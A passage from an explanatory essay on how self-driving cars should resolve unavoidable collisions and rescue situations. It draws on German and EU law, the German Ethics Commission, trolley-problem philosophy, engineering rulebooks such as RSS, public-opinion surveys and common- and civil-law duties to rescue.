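Lawmakers have amended both sets of rules, apparently without changing these priorities. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) amends the Road Traffic Act and, in the German decree, changes only the section on test permits. The parliament's research service says the underlying bill's changes on automated driving are meant to simplify terminology. Its survey of 28 May 2026 still lists the three requirements for the accident-avoidance system, though it uses the text as amended in February. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), a later government bill, would amend the Road Traffic Act again, so a designer should check the current wording.

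*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* leaves Annex II unchanged and adds a separate annex for self-parking cars, with a top speed of 30 km/h. These cars must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. Lawmakers could presumably demand this because a car at parking speed can stop within a few metres. The low speed removes most of the conflicts that a ranking would have to settle.

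Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. These targets concern the total level of safety, and the act does not rank one safety objective above another. Judged by those two targets alone, a fleet could pass while shifting some risk from its passengers to cyclists, as long as total risk fell far enough.

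The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185 and describes it as uniform provisions for approving such systems in cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers.

### What the German Ethics Commission proposed

The German clauses derive from a 2017 report by an ethics commission that the transport minister appointed. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. Kirchmair traces the duty to reduce harm to the commission's Rule 2 and the priority of human life to its Rule 7. Rule 7 is more explicit than the act because it requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

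The ban on weighing personal characteristics comes from the opening of Rule 9. Parliament left out the rest of that rule, which:

- prohibits offsetting victims against one another;
- allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable";
- forbids the parties who generate mobility risks to sacrifice people who are not involved.

The Mercedes rule, a later decree, partly overlaps with Rule 9's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people but is weaker. Rule 9 limits what a car may do to a bystander, while the decree only prevents the car from ranking her below its passengers. The two also protect different people. The decree protects the driver of an oncoming car because she is outside the vehicle, but she may not count as uninvolved under Rule 9 because she helps create the risks of traffic.

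Parliament had some reason to leave out the ban on offsetting, since the commission could not agree on how to explain it. In its report, the commission first suggests that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Nobody would know in advance who the victims would be, so the policy would have been in their interest too. The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it says that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when the people involved are all already in imminent danger, though its members openly disagreed about this.

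Rule 8 states that a real choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation and cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. The commission noted that a human driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission did not think it could readily be turned into a program written beforehand.

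### May a car harm fewer people to spare more?

Suppose a car cannot stop and will hit five people unless it swerves and kills one person standing to the side. Neither the German act nor the EU regulation expressly settles what it should do. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act rules out counting lives, given the views of the commission and the Constitutional Court, but want a clear statement. Kirchmair finds no such general prohibition in the act, and notes that the EU regulation's duty to minimise risks could be read as permitting the swerve.

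Most German legal scholars would prohibit programming a car to kill one person at the side of the road to save five others. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes human dignity inviolable. The Constitutional Court relied on this principle in a case about hijacked aircraft, holding that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce them to mere instruments. Applied to the road, the argument is that every life has inviolable worth, so saving five people cannot justify killing one, and that a state requiring such programming would be ordering that person's death in advance.

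Kirchmair replies that the aircraft is a poor model for a car crash. Shooting down a plane is a deliberate act that is almost certain to kill everyone on board. A car usually compares probabilities, because it is uncertain whether a collision will happen or whether the victim would survive it. Lawmakers also write the rule before anyone knows who will be in the larger group. Since all road users face similar risks, each has a reason to prefer a rule that spares the larger group.

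This reply relies on uncertainty about the outcome, so it works better for ordinary risk than for the case of the five, where the car would certainly kill the person at the side. The argument from ignorance also depends on the commission's condition that everyone's risk falls equally. Someone who usually walks alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who usually travels by bus, so the walker gains less from the policy and might even lose by it.

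Kirchmair's own argument starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must take reasonable precautions against known dangers to life, including in road traffic. If software could save the larger group, a state that prohibits this lets people die whom it could have saved. Without a rule, manufacturers would decide, and choosing at random would lead to more deaths over time. Kirchmair therefore concludes that every option interferes with the right to life and needs a justification, and that the duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even if the smaller group will almost certainly die.

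The main difficulty is that Article 2 also restricts killing by the state. Its exceptions cover arrests, riots and defence against unlawful violence, and Kirchmair concedes that none of them fits a traffic accident. The nearest precedent is the Finogenov case, in which Russian forces used gas to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre. The court found that using the gas did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. However, the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas the swerve does not help the person at the side. The Austrian scholar Iris Eisenberger draws the opposite conclusion from Article 2, that an algorithm may not be written to kill the smallest number of people.

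Kirchmair accepts that the Convention arguably neither requires nor prohibits such programming, and that probably only a ruling from the court could settle the matter. The duty to take precautions gives good support to rules that lower the total risk on the roads. It gives much weaker support to steering at a particular person, because a duty to take reasonable precautions does not obviously include a duty to kill. Until a court or parliament decides, a designer in Germany who brakes and never swerves towards a bystander stays within the decree's wording, while one who programs the swerve has no express permission for it. (The philosophical case for and against counting lives raises further questions, which do not depend on either text.)

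### Breaking a road rule to avoid a collision

A car is much more likely to have to choose between colliding and breaking a traffic rule. D'Amato and colleagues, a team from Ford and Stanford, argue in a University of Michigan law journal that American law already resolves most of these cases. Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer on the team, explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the work began with Ford's policy of always following the law. The team wanted to know whether an automated car may ever break a traffic rule.

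Under the necessity defence, a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In Florida, the defendant must have reasonably believed that there was an emergency and must not have intentionally caused it. The emergency must have threatened someone with significant and imminent harm, with no reasonable way to avoid that harm except by breaking the law. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. This last condition is easy to meet if a car crosses a line on an empty road to avoid hitting a pedestrian, because crossing the line hurts nobody.

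Sometimes a driver doesn't need a defence because the rule itself allows for exceptions. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical". In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court explained that a driver may leave the lane without committing an offence when that is a prudent way to avoid an unexpected fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Other rules are stricter. A Florida court held that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop. Such rulings apply only in their own state, and few traffic cases reach an appeal court, so a developer will often find no precedent.

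From this material, D'Amato and colleagues derive a strict ranking. The car must maintain its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, then follow the traffic code. They express the duty of care as a minimum distance around the car, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the minimum distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
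2. If that is impossible, give up the minimum distance from the person or object it is about to hit, but still avoid the collision and obey the code.
3. If that is also impossible, break the code to avoid the collision, keep the minimum distance from everyone else, and return to compliance or reach a safe state by the end of the trajectory.
4. If no such trajectory exists, brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce the impact, still without coming too close to anyone else.

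In their example, a pedestrian steps in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If crossing would bring it too close to oncoming traffic, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. Gerdes argues that a car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without drawing in anyone who was driving lawfully. He also thinks that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

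This order has a drawback that the example partly obscures. A car can come within the minimum distance of the oncoming car without hitting it, and the other driver might only have to brake sharply. Yet the ranking puts avoiding even that breach above saving the pedestrian's life. The result depends on how large the minimum distance is, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious distance could prevent a car from taking evasive action. When deciding whether the car may break a rule, they also count every collision as harm, however severe, which makes the test easier to program but leaves it unable to distinguish a scraped bumper from a death.

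Gerdes's argument about responsibility does not cover every case either. Under the team's definition, the danger may also come from a falling object or the automated car's own mistake. If the car has misjudged its speed, it could hit a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong. The team still holds that a car should break a traffic rule to avoid injuring someone even when it caused the emergency, although its maker might then be unable to claim necessity.

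When no collision is imminent, the car must obey clear rules and may use judgement only where the law calls for it. For example, if the code allows drivers to cross into the opposing lane to pass an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go around it when this is reasonably safe. It may not exceed a fixed speed limit just because other drivers do. On Wongpiromsarn's highway, the car would keep to the limit even if doing so made a crash somewhat more likely, because a higher risk is not yet an imminent collision. D'Amato and colleagues advise developers who think a rule does not improve safety to raise it with the regulator. They argue that this is more transparent than letting companies choose which laws their cars obey, and that it lets lawmakers change how the cars drive by changing the traffic code.

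## Ethical arguments about whose safety comes first

A designer who complies with the German decree still has to decide whether a car may swerve towards one person to spare several, how much risk its passengers should bear to protect people outside it, and whether it matters who caused the danger. Philosophers developed many of the relevant arguments through thought experiments about runaway trams, decades before anyone applied them to autonomous cars.

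### Does a car that stays in its lane harm anyone?

Most people think harming someone is harder to justify than failing to prevent the same harm. If swerving into someone counts as harming them, while staying in the lane only counts as allowing a collision, then there is a reason to program the car to stay in its lane even when more people would be hit.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to help them. Foot thought the negative duty was generally stricter, which is why sending poisoned food to starving people is worse than sending nothing.

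Foot applied the distinction between negative duties (not to harm) and positive duties (to help) to two people who can each bring about one death instead of five. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five men working on one track and towards one man on another. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, and most of us are appalled at the idea. The driver has a negative duty to everyone on both tracks and will break it whatever he does, so Foot concluded that he should do the least injury he can.

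A self-driving car is much like the tram. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) pointed out that a driver who does nothing still drives his trolley into the five and kills them. By the same reasoning, a car that stays in its lane and runs over a pedestrian harms her just as much as one that swerves into her. Because staying in the lane also counts as acting, Asimov's later revision, which treats harm through action as worse than harm through inaction, would give the car no reason to do so.

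Thomson then changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley. If the bystander does nothing, she lets the five die but kills nobody. An emergency steering system that takes over from a human driver only when a crash is imminent is in a similar position. It can let the driver hit the people ahead, or it can steer the car at someone who was safe. The same swerve may therefore need more justification in a driver-assistance system than in a robotaxi, although Thomson thought that the bystander, like the driver, may turn the trolley.

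Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm can simply be applied to driverless cars, because no human is steering when they crash. In Woollard's example of a human driver, Bob is racing to hospital with a snakebite. If he pushes a boulder out of the road and it crushes Victor on the slope below, he has harmed Victor. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't stop to block it with his car, he has only allowed the harm, because his only connection to the death is that his car was not in the way.

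On this account, a moving car that hits someone seems to do harm whichever lane it is in, since its own motion directly causes the injury. But Woollard argues that whether it does harm also depends on how we understand a machine's behaviour and on what people expect of those who put such cars on the road, and that society may have to negotiate a convention. It is also unclear what follows for a designer who wrote the software months earlier.

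Woollard argues that people are permitted to stand by because our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if we always had to use them to prevent harm. A car has no life of its own to protect in this way, but its passengers do, so the permission may still matter when a swerve would endanger them. When a swerve would damage only the car, it is hard to see what the permission would protect. The claim that going straight harms nobody is therefore a poor reason to keep a car in its lane, though a designer may have other reasons, such as making the car predictable.

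### Swerving towards one person to spare several

If the car will harm someone whatever it does, Foot's advice to the tram driver suggests that it should hit as few people as possible. Kirchmair recounts a similar case that the German jurist Josef Kohler discussed in 1915, long before Foot, in which a driver cannot stop in time and there are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler asked whether a court should punish the driver for steering into one person when going straight would have killed another, and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair warns that declining to punish one driver afterwards is different from instructing every car in advance to make the same choice.

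Thomson also shows that the number of deaths cannot be the whole explanation. Everyone she asked agreed that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, and that nobody may push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. She thought turning the trolley was different because it redirects an existing threat, and the means of doing so do not themselves violate an important right of the person who dies.

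An ordinary swerve passes both tests, because the threat is the car itself and changing direction violates nobody's rights. A self-driving truck would fail the second test if it pushed an occupied car into the path of a runaway lorry to keep the lorry from reaching a crowd. As in the footbridge case, it would be moving someone into danger and using them to stop the lorry.

One of Thomson's less famous cases is closer to a car mounting the pavement. A mayor sets out picnic tables on a disused track and guarantees that no trolley will ever be turned onto it. Thomson thinks the mayor may not then turn a trolley onto someone having lunch there, even to save five workmen, because the promise gave that person a right against him. She was surprised that some people disagreed. Pedestrians similarly rely on the law to keep cars off the pavement. The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody has promised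 them that no car will ever leave the road, but it suggests that swerving onto a pavement needs a stronger reason than swerving into another lane.

Thomson also holds that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to, and that the bystander wrongs the person she kills even though she acts permissibly. If Thomson is right, a designer could defend either setting, and there would be a reason to compensate the person the car hits, however good the decision was.

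Kirchmair uses an argument from ignorance, which the German commission also considered, to defend the policy rather than the choice made in a single crash. Suppose six people know that five of them will be in a car's path and one will be standing to the side, but not who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car always goes straight and a one in six chance if it always swerves, so all six have a selfish reason to choose swerving.

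One objection is that real road users never agreed to any such policy. Thomson rejects a similar idea, that track workmen accept the risk of being hit when they take the job. The workmen never consented to being run down to save others, and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the six people on the tracks were children. Actual consent therefore cannot justify the policy, but the argument from ignorance can still hold because it claims only that the policy would have been in everyone's interest.

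The more serious difficulty is that people often do know something about where they will end up. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, gives his helmet example with two motorcyclists, one of whom the car must hit. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the crash would kill a helmeted rider 20% of the time and a bareheaded rider 60% of the time:

| Policy | Helmeted rider's risk | Bareheaded rider's risk | Average |
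|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Always hit the helmeted rider | 20% | 0% | 10% |

A rider who did not know whether she would be wearing a helmet would choose the second policy, because it halves her risk. But riders do know whether they wear helmets, and the policy doubles the risk for those who always do. Lin adds that some riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, which would increase deaths in other crashes. Owners of cars with a good safety record would face the same problem if software were programmed to hit sturdy vehicles over others.

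So a policy has to lower the average risk and also lower the risk of any group that can see in advance that it will be hit more often, or at least offer that group something in return. Braking earlier near crossings will usually pass this test, while choosing whom to hit by how well they would survive will often fail it. Whether swerving towards the smaller group passes depends on how often people who travel alone are also part of larger groups.

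### Passengers and people outside

German and EU law forbid a car to rank its passengers' lives above those of outsiders, but a designer may still put outsiders first. One reason to do so, according to Lin, is that whoever uses an autonomous car on public roads has introduced a risk and may therefore be obliged to bear most of the harm, at least when the car would otherwise hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

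In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that a self-driving car should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to its users, because choosing to use the car usually creates some liability to harm. By "liable" he means that a person has lost her right against a harm through something she did. She need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything.

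This argument works best for an adult who takes a car for fun. Liability requires a voluntary choice and a reasonable alternative. A child in the back seat hasn't made a choice, and a blind passenger may have no other practical way to travel. Kauppinen accepts that liability comes in degrees, and that a driver plausibly has none if only they can get a heart attack victim to hospital in time. A passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of driving may even have made the streets safer, if the robotaxi drives more safely than they do. The argument therefore supports giving outsiders somewhat more weight, or favouring them when the risks are about equal, but not a strict ranking that puts them first. A strict ranking could require a car to kill its passenger to slightly reduce a pedestrian's risk of death.

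Passengers get the benefit of the trip, whereas a pedestrian beside the road gets only the risk. This imbalance partly evens out over time, because most passengers are pedestrians on other days. It doesn't even out for people who never ride in autonomous cars, and they have the strongest complaint if the cars favour passengers.

People outside the car are more vulnerable than passengers, who have seat belts, airbags and a steel body around them, and this is another reason to protect them first. But a planner that compares expected injuries already accounts for this difference. If hitting a wall has a 2% chance of killing the passenger and hitting a motorcyclist has a 40% chance of killing the rider, the planner will steer into the wall without a special rule. Adding a weight for vulnerability would count the same fact twice. The designer needs a separate rule only if the violation measure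 leaves vulnerability out, as a measure based on impact speed would.

Comparing expected deaths can also lead a car to kill its own passenger on very uncertain evidence. In one of Lin's cases, a car carrying one person on a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane. It can hit the bus, which puts 30 people at risk, including its own passenger, or drive off the cliff, which is certain to kill the passenger. If each person has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, the expected toll is ten deaths and the car should drive off the cliff. The choice reverses when the chance falls below one in 30. At 4% per person, the expected toll is 1.2 deaths and the car drives off the cliff, while at 3% it is 0.9 and the car hits the bus. A planner is unlikely to estimate such a probability to within one percentage point.

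Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) used six online surveys to find out what people think of such sacrifices. Between June and November 2015, they recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with notes.

| Survey | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
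| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice when it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Imagining a relative on board, people put their likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties at 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protects its passengers (medians) |
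| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, a car that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy (medians) |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of considering a purchase was 21 out of 100 if the government enforced the sacrifice and 59 if it did not |

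In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of cars that would sacrifice them and were happy for others to own such cars, but did not want to buy one. The researchers call this a social dilemma and warn that a law requiring the sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying safer cars. That depends on the length of the delay and how much safer the cars are, which the surveys did not measure. The participants were not necessarily representative of Americans, and they were judging products that nobody could yet buy. The gap between approving of these cars and wanting to buy one may also matter less for robotaxis, because the company chooses the software and passengers rarely compare crash settings before a ride.

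The second survey does not fit well with Kauppinen's default. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, fewer than a quarter of participants wanted the car to sacrifice the passenger. Participants seem to have cared mainly about the number of lives, and did not see using the car as a reason to bear the risk.

### When somebody caused the danger

Kauppinen thinks that responsibility for the danger can matter more than the number of people at risk. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen argues that Ricky should not steer towards Sven, even though steering would endanger one person instead of three, because the students created the danger and Sven did not. Foot had already noted that it may matter whether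 the person who would suffer is uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes reaches the same conclusion by appealing to road users' expectation that people who follow the rules and take care should be able to travel safely. If a cyclist breaks the rules, he argues, a car must not avoid the cyclist by swerving into a driver who has followed them. He adds that the car couldn't reliably tell which crash would do less harm, because nobody can predict how the other people will react or what a particular impact will do to them.

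Most people would probably agree about Sven, but the principle is harder to apply to a child who runs after a ball. A small child is hardly responsible for the danger, so on Kauppinen's view she keeps her full right not to be hit. A pedestrian with dementia, or one running from an attacker, might keep that right too. A car may detect that someone is crossing against a red light, but it is unlikely to detect the reason.

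Kauppinen concludes that human drivers have an advantage here, and that this is a reason to restrict self-driving vehicles around people, to be weighed against the lives the vehicles would save. The advantage is probably small, because Ricky has time in the story to recognise the students, whereas a real driver with half a second mostly reacts. Kirchmair notes that such reactions are nothing like conscious, considered decisions.

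Engineers can avoid guessing at motives by using legal fault. Censi and colleagues did this in a simulated emergency, where their car stayed in its lane instead of swerving into the opposite one. A vehicle ahead was travelling the wrong way in the car's lane, so its driver would have been at fault for a crash there, whereas the car would have been at fault for a crash in the opposite lane.

The ranking changed the car's path as intended, but this case is only a mild test of whether the ranking is good. With a 12-metre gap and full braking throughout, the car would have hit the vehicle in its own lane at roughly 4 m/s, or 15 km/h. Swerving would have lowered that speed somewhat, so the car was using fault to choose between two fairly slow crashes. To stop fault from outweighing a much worse crash, a designer could sort collisions into a few bands of severity, rank the bands first and use fault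 only within each band. The car would then consider fault when choosing between hitting three drunk pedestrians and hitting one sober one, but not when choosing between a death and minor damage.

Censi and colleagues state that their example fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. RSS defines how a car must drive so that it never causes a crash. Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

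d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the one in front. The response time of the following car is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.)

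For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 40 metres. If B is 10 m/s², the figure the German decree uses for predicting other vehicles, the gap grows to about 45 metres. A car following at 42 metres would therefore comply with the rule under the first assumption but not the second. A ranking by fault depends on such parameters, so whoever sets them also helps decide who bears the harm.

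If everyone kept to rules like this, there would be no collisions. But as Gerdes points out, RSS does not explicitly handle a collision that has become unavoidable, even though the car will still act in some way. The rulebook goes further because it can compare two trajectories that both end in a crash.

Fault is less useful when it lies with the car. Suppose the software misjudges a wet road and the car can no longer stop for five people at a crossing. Thomson describes a surgeon whose careless mistake with a drug will kill five patients unless he takes organs from a healthy man. She thinks he still may not operate, even though he will then have killed the five. Having caused the danger does not give him a stronger claim on someone who had nothing to do with it. Likewise, the car's error does not make it more permissible for the car to hit a bystander. The passengers did not make the error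 either. If anyone should bear the cost, it is the manufacturer, which can do so only by paying compensation afterwards.

### Public opinion as evidence

The largest survey on these questions is the Moral Machine, a website built at the MIT Media Lab. Gali Katznelson writes that visitors decided which unavoidable harm a driverless car should cause. According to Kirchmair, more than two million people took part, and the characters in its scenarios included children, the elderly, doctors and the homeless, in groups of different sizes.

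Most people wanted the car to save five people even if one died as a result. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for staying on course was among the weakest, so participants don't seem to have considered it much better than swerving.

The preference for the young conflicts with German and EU law, which forbid weighing personal characteristics. Lin reaches the same conclusion from the professional code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which commits members not to discriminate by age. On this basis, Lin concludes that they should not program a car to hit an 80-year-old instead of an eight-year-old.

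The design may also have exaggerated such preferences. Visitors had to pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thought age should not matter still had to choose between the old and the young. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people chose equal treatment for traits such as gender and social status when given that option.

John Harris objected in a talk that the experiment overlooked a moral limit, namely that drivers are not automatically entitled to kill innocent road users whenever the alternative puts them at even a slight risk. If he is right, the experiment should never have asked people to vote on some of the options.

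Kirchmair takes a middle position. He thinks lawmakers should not ignore a clear and valid tendency in public opinion, partly because people have to accept the cars. But Foot and Thomson examined cases where a small change in how the deaths come about reverses the verdict, even though the number of deaths stays the same. Survey support for saving five people in one scenario may therefore not extend to another.

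These surveys also describe outcomes that are certain, but ordinary driving almost never involves a choice between certain deaths. A car passing a cyclist might move half a metre towards the centre line, lowering the cyclist's chance of death by two in a billion and raising the passenger's by one in a billion. Someone's willingness to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians does not show whether they would approve of this shift in risk. In the second survey, support for a sacrifice was low at one life for one and high at one for ten, but these results may not show how people weigh small risks. People may readily accept a tiny risk for a stranger's benefit and still refuse to die for ten. A designer deciding how much room to give the cyclist would learn more by asking people about small risks, from both the cyclist's and the passenger's point of view.

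## The duty to rescue in law and ethics

The arguments about swerving concern people whom the car threatens. A machine may also come across someone in danger it did not cause, such as a driver trapped in a burning wreck. Asimov's First Law would require every robot to help. People's legal duties are much weaker and depend on the country, the bystander's relationship to the victim and how the danger arose.

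### No general duty in the common law

The common law, which most English-speaking countries follow, does not generally require strangers to help one another. The Ontario High Court of Justice noted in *Matthews et al. v. MacLaren et al* (1969) that a person on a dock may ignore a drowning man's cries and even refuse to throw him a life ring.

Legal scholars have attacked this rule for more than a century. In 1908 James Barr Ames, the dean of Harvard Law School, proposed punishing anyone who let another person die or suffer great bodily harm when they could have prevented it with little or no inconvenience. Linden recounts in *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans* (2016) how Ames lost the argument to Francis Bohlen, who thought no distinction in the common law was more fundamental than the one between injuring people and failing to help them. Bohlen later drafted the relevant section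 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The Restatement's third edition still contains no general duty to rescue.

The judges had practical reasons as well as a dislike of enforced unselfishness. Linden (1971), in *Rescuers and Good Samaritans*, asks which of the many people on a crowded beach should be liable for a man who drowns in full view of them all. Any rule that requires rescue also has to define how much danger a rescuer must accept and how long she must look after a bleeding stranger once she has stopped to help, and these limits are hard to set.

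### Countries that punish failure to help

Section 323c of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence not to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected. This is the case in particular when a person could help without substantial danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison. In 2016 a man collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen and later died. Several customers who had stepped over him received fines of several thousand euros. Prosecutors did not charge the customer who phoned the emergency services.

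The fines were for failing to help, not for the death. Breaching this general duty does not in itself make a bystander a guarantor, someone with a special legal responsibility to protect the victim (Heinrich, 2025, *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB*). A guarantor, such as a parent, can be guilty of homicide for letting a child die.

German law sets the same maximum penalty for obstructing a person who is helping or wants to help. Prittwitz (2018) explains in *Strafschärfung als Kriminalpolitik* that criminal law previously protected only organised rescuers, such as fire and ambulance crews, from obstruction.

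France is harsher, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, and higher maximums when the victim is below a set age. A witness commits the offence only if she knows of the danger, can help without risk to herself or anyone else, and chooses not to. Service-Public's *What is non-assistance to a person in danger?* gives the example of a woman trapped in her car in a fast-flowing river after a collision. The other driver calls the emergency services but does not go in after her. He commits no offence because going in would endanger him.

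Under French law, phoning for help isn't always enough. The statute refers to helping in person "or" summoning help, but according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a 2013 ruling held that a witness must do both if necessary.

The two countries also word the limit on risk differently. The French text excuses a witness if helping would involve risk, whereas the German text sets the threshold at substantial danger. On a literal reading, a chance of spraining an ankle would excuse a bystander in France but not in Germany. The French text also does not require rescues that would put third parties at risk. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms has the same exception and adds one for any other "valid reason".

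Five American states have general rescue laws, but the penalties are modest. Vermont's maximum is a $100 fine (Melkevik 2018, *Against Samaritan Laws*).

### When the common law does require help

Common-law judges have made exceptions when they saw a reason why a particular person should help. One such reason is a special relationship with the victim. The Restatement's list includes carriers and their passengers, employers and their workers, and schools and their pupils. Linden suggested in 1971 that courts found these duties easier to impose because the person under the duty usually profits from the relationship.

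*Torts* (Binchy, 1974), a survey of recent Canadian rulings, describes a case in which a hotel bar served a regular customer for five hours, although he was plainly drunk, and then turned him out near a busy highway, where a car hit him. The hotel had profited from serving him and knew of the danger, and the courts held it partly liable. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to impose a similar duty on the hosts of a private party after a guest drove away drunk and injured someone in another car.

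Public office can also create a duty. In another case in Binchy's survey, a driver in Ontario knocked down a lit barrier that marked a detour around roadworks. The police left flares that would burn for 20 minutes and waited more than 90 minutes to notify the highways department, whose workers took another 90 minutes to arrive. By then another driver had crashed into the unmarked works. The Court of Appeal held that officers, unlike ordinary citizens, had a duty to warn approaching traffic.

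People who create a danger must help those it threatens, and may have to help even if they were not at fault. In a Manitoba case that Linden discusses, a driver hit a signpost without being negligent, left it bent over and did not report it. Another motorist, illegally overtaking on the strip between the lanes, died when the post impaled him. The majority dismissed the claim because nobody could have foreseen the accident. A dissenting judge thought the first driver was more than a passer-by, because he had helped create the hazard and had had time to see it.

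A person can also take on a duty by starting to help. In a New York case from 1935, a woman fell ill in a department store, and the staff kept her in its infirmary for six hours without medical care. The store was liable even if it had no initial duty to help her, because moving her out of sight had prevented other people from calling an ambulance.

### Horsley v. MacLaren

On 7 May 1966, Kenneth MacLaren was steering his cabin cruiser, the *Ogopogo*, across Lake Ontario with friends on board. One of them, Roland Matthews, fell backwards into water at about 7°C. MacLaren reversed towards him and cut the engines, but the boat drifted away, so he reversed again. After three or four minutes another guest, John Horsley, dived in to help, and the cold killed him. Matthews also died. A third guest, Jean Jones, then jumped in. Her husband took the controls, turned the boat around and approached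 bow first, and the others pulled her out alive.

Two experienced captains testified that MacLaren should have turned and approached bow first, which would have taken one or two minutes, or slightly more. He reversed instead, which made him lose sight of Matthews and brought the propellers towards him.

The trial judge held that MacLaren had a duty to rescue his guest, much as a carrier has a duty to rescue a passenger. Canadian shipping law required captains to help anyone in danger at sea, even an enemy national, if they could do so without serious danger to their own vessel, crew and passengers. The judge reasoned that the common law could hardly require less for a guest. He found that MacLaren had been negligent, partly because alcohol had impaired his judgement.

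Matthews's family still lost, because the shock of the cold water might have killed him no matter how well MacLaren steered. Horsley's family won because the botched rescue had led him to dive in.

The Ontario Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in favour of Horsley's family, and in 1971 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the reversal by three votes to two. Both the majority and the dissent accepted that MacLaren had a duty to rescue Matthews, but the majority concluded that he had not created a new danger that induced Horsley to dive. The judges assessed MacLaren's decisions by how the emergency had looked to him at the time, rather than by a standard that experts had worked out afterwards in calm conditions (UBC Wiki, *Torts/Negligence Rescuers*).

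Justice Bora Laskin dissented. He argued that MacLaren had chosen the wrong manoeuvre, not just carried out the right one badly, and that nothing had prevented him from doing what Jones did minutes later. Laskin also said that a captain must try to rescue a passenger who falls overboard, even through the passenger's own carelessness, but only if this is consistent with the safety of the other passengers and concern for his own.

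The majority was lenient because MacLaren had to act in a hurry. The same leniency would be harder to justify for a rescue procedure written months earlier.

### Stopping after a crash

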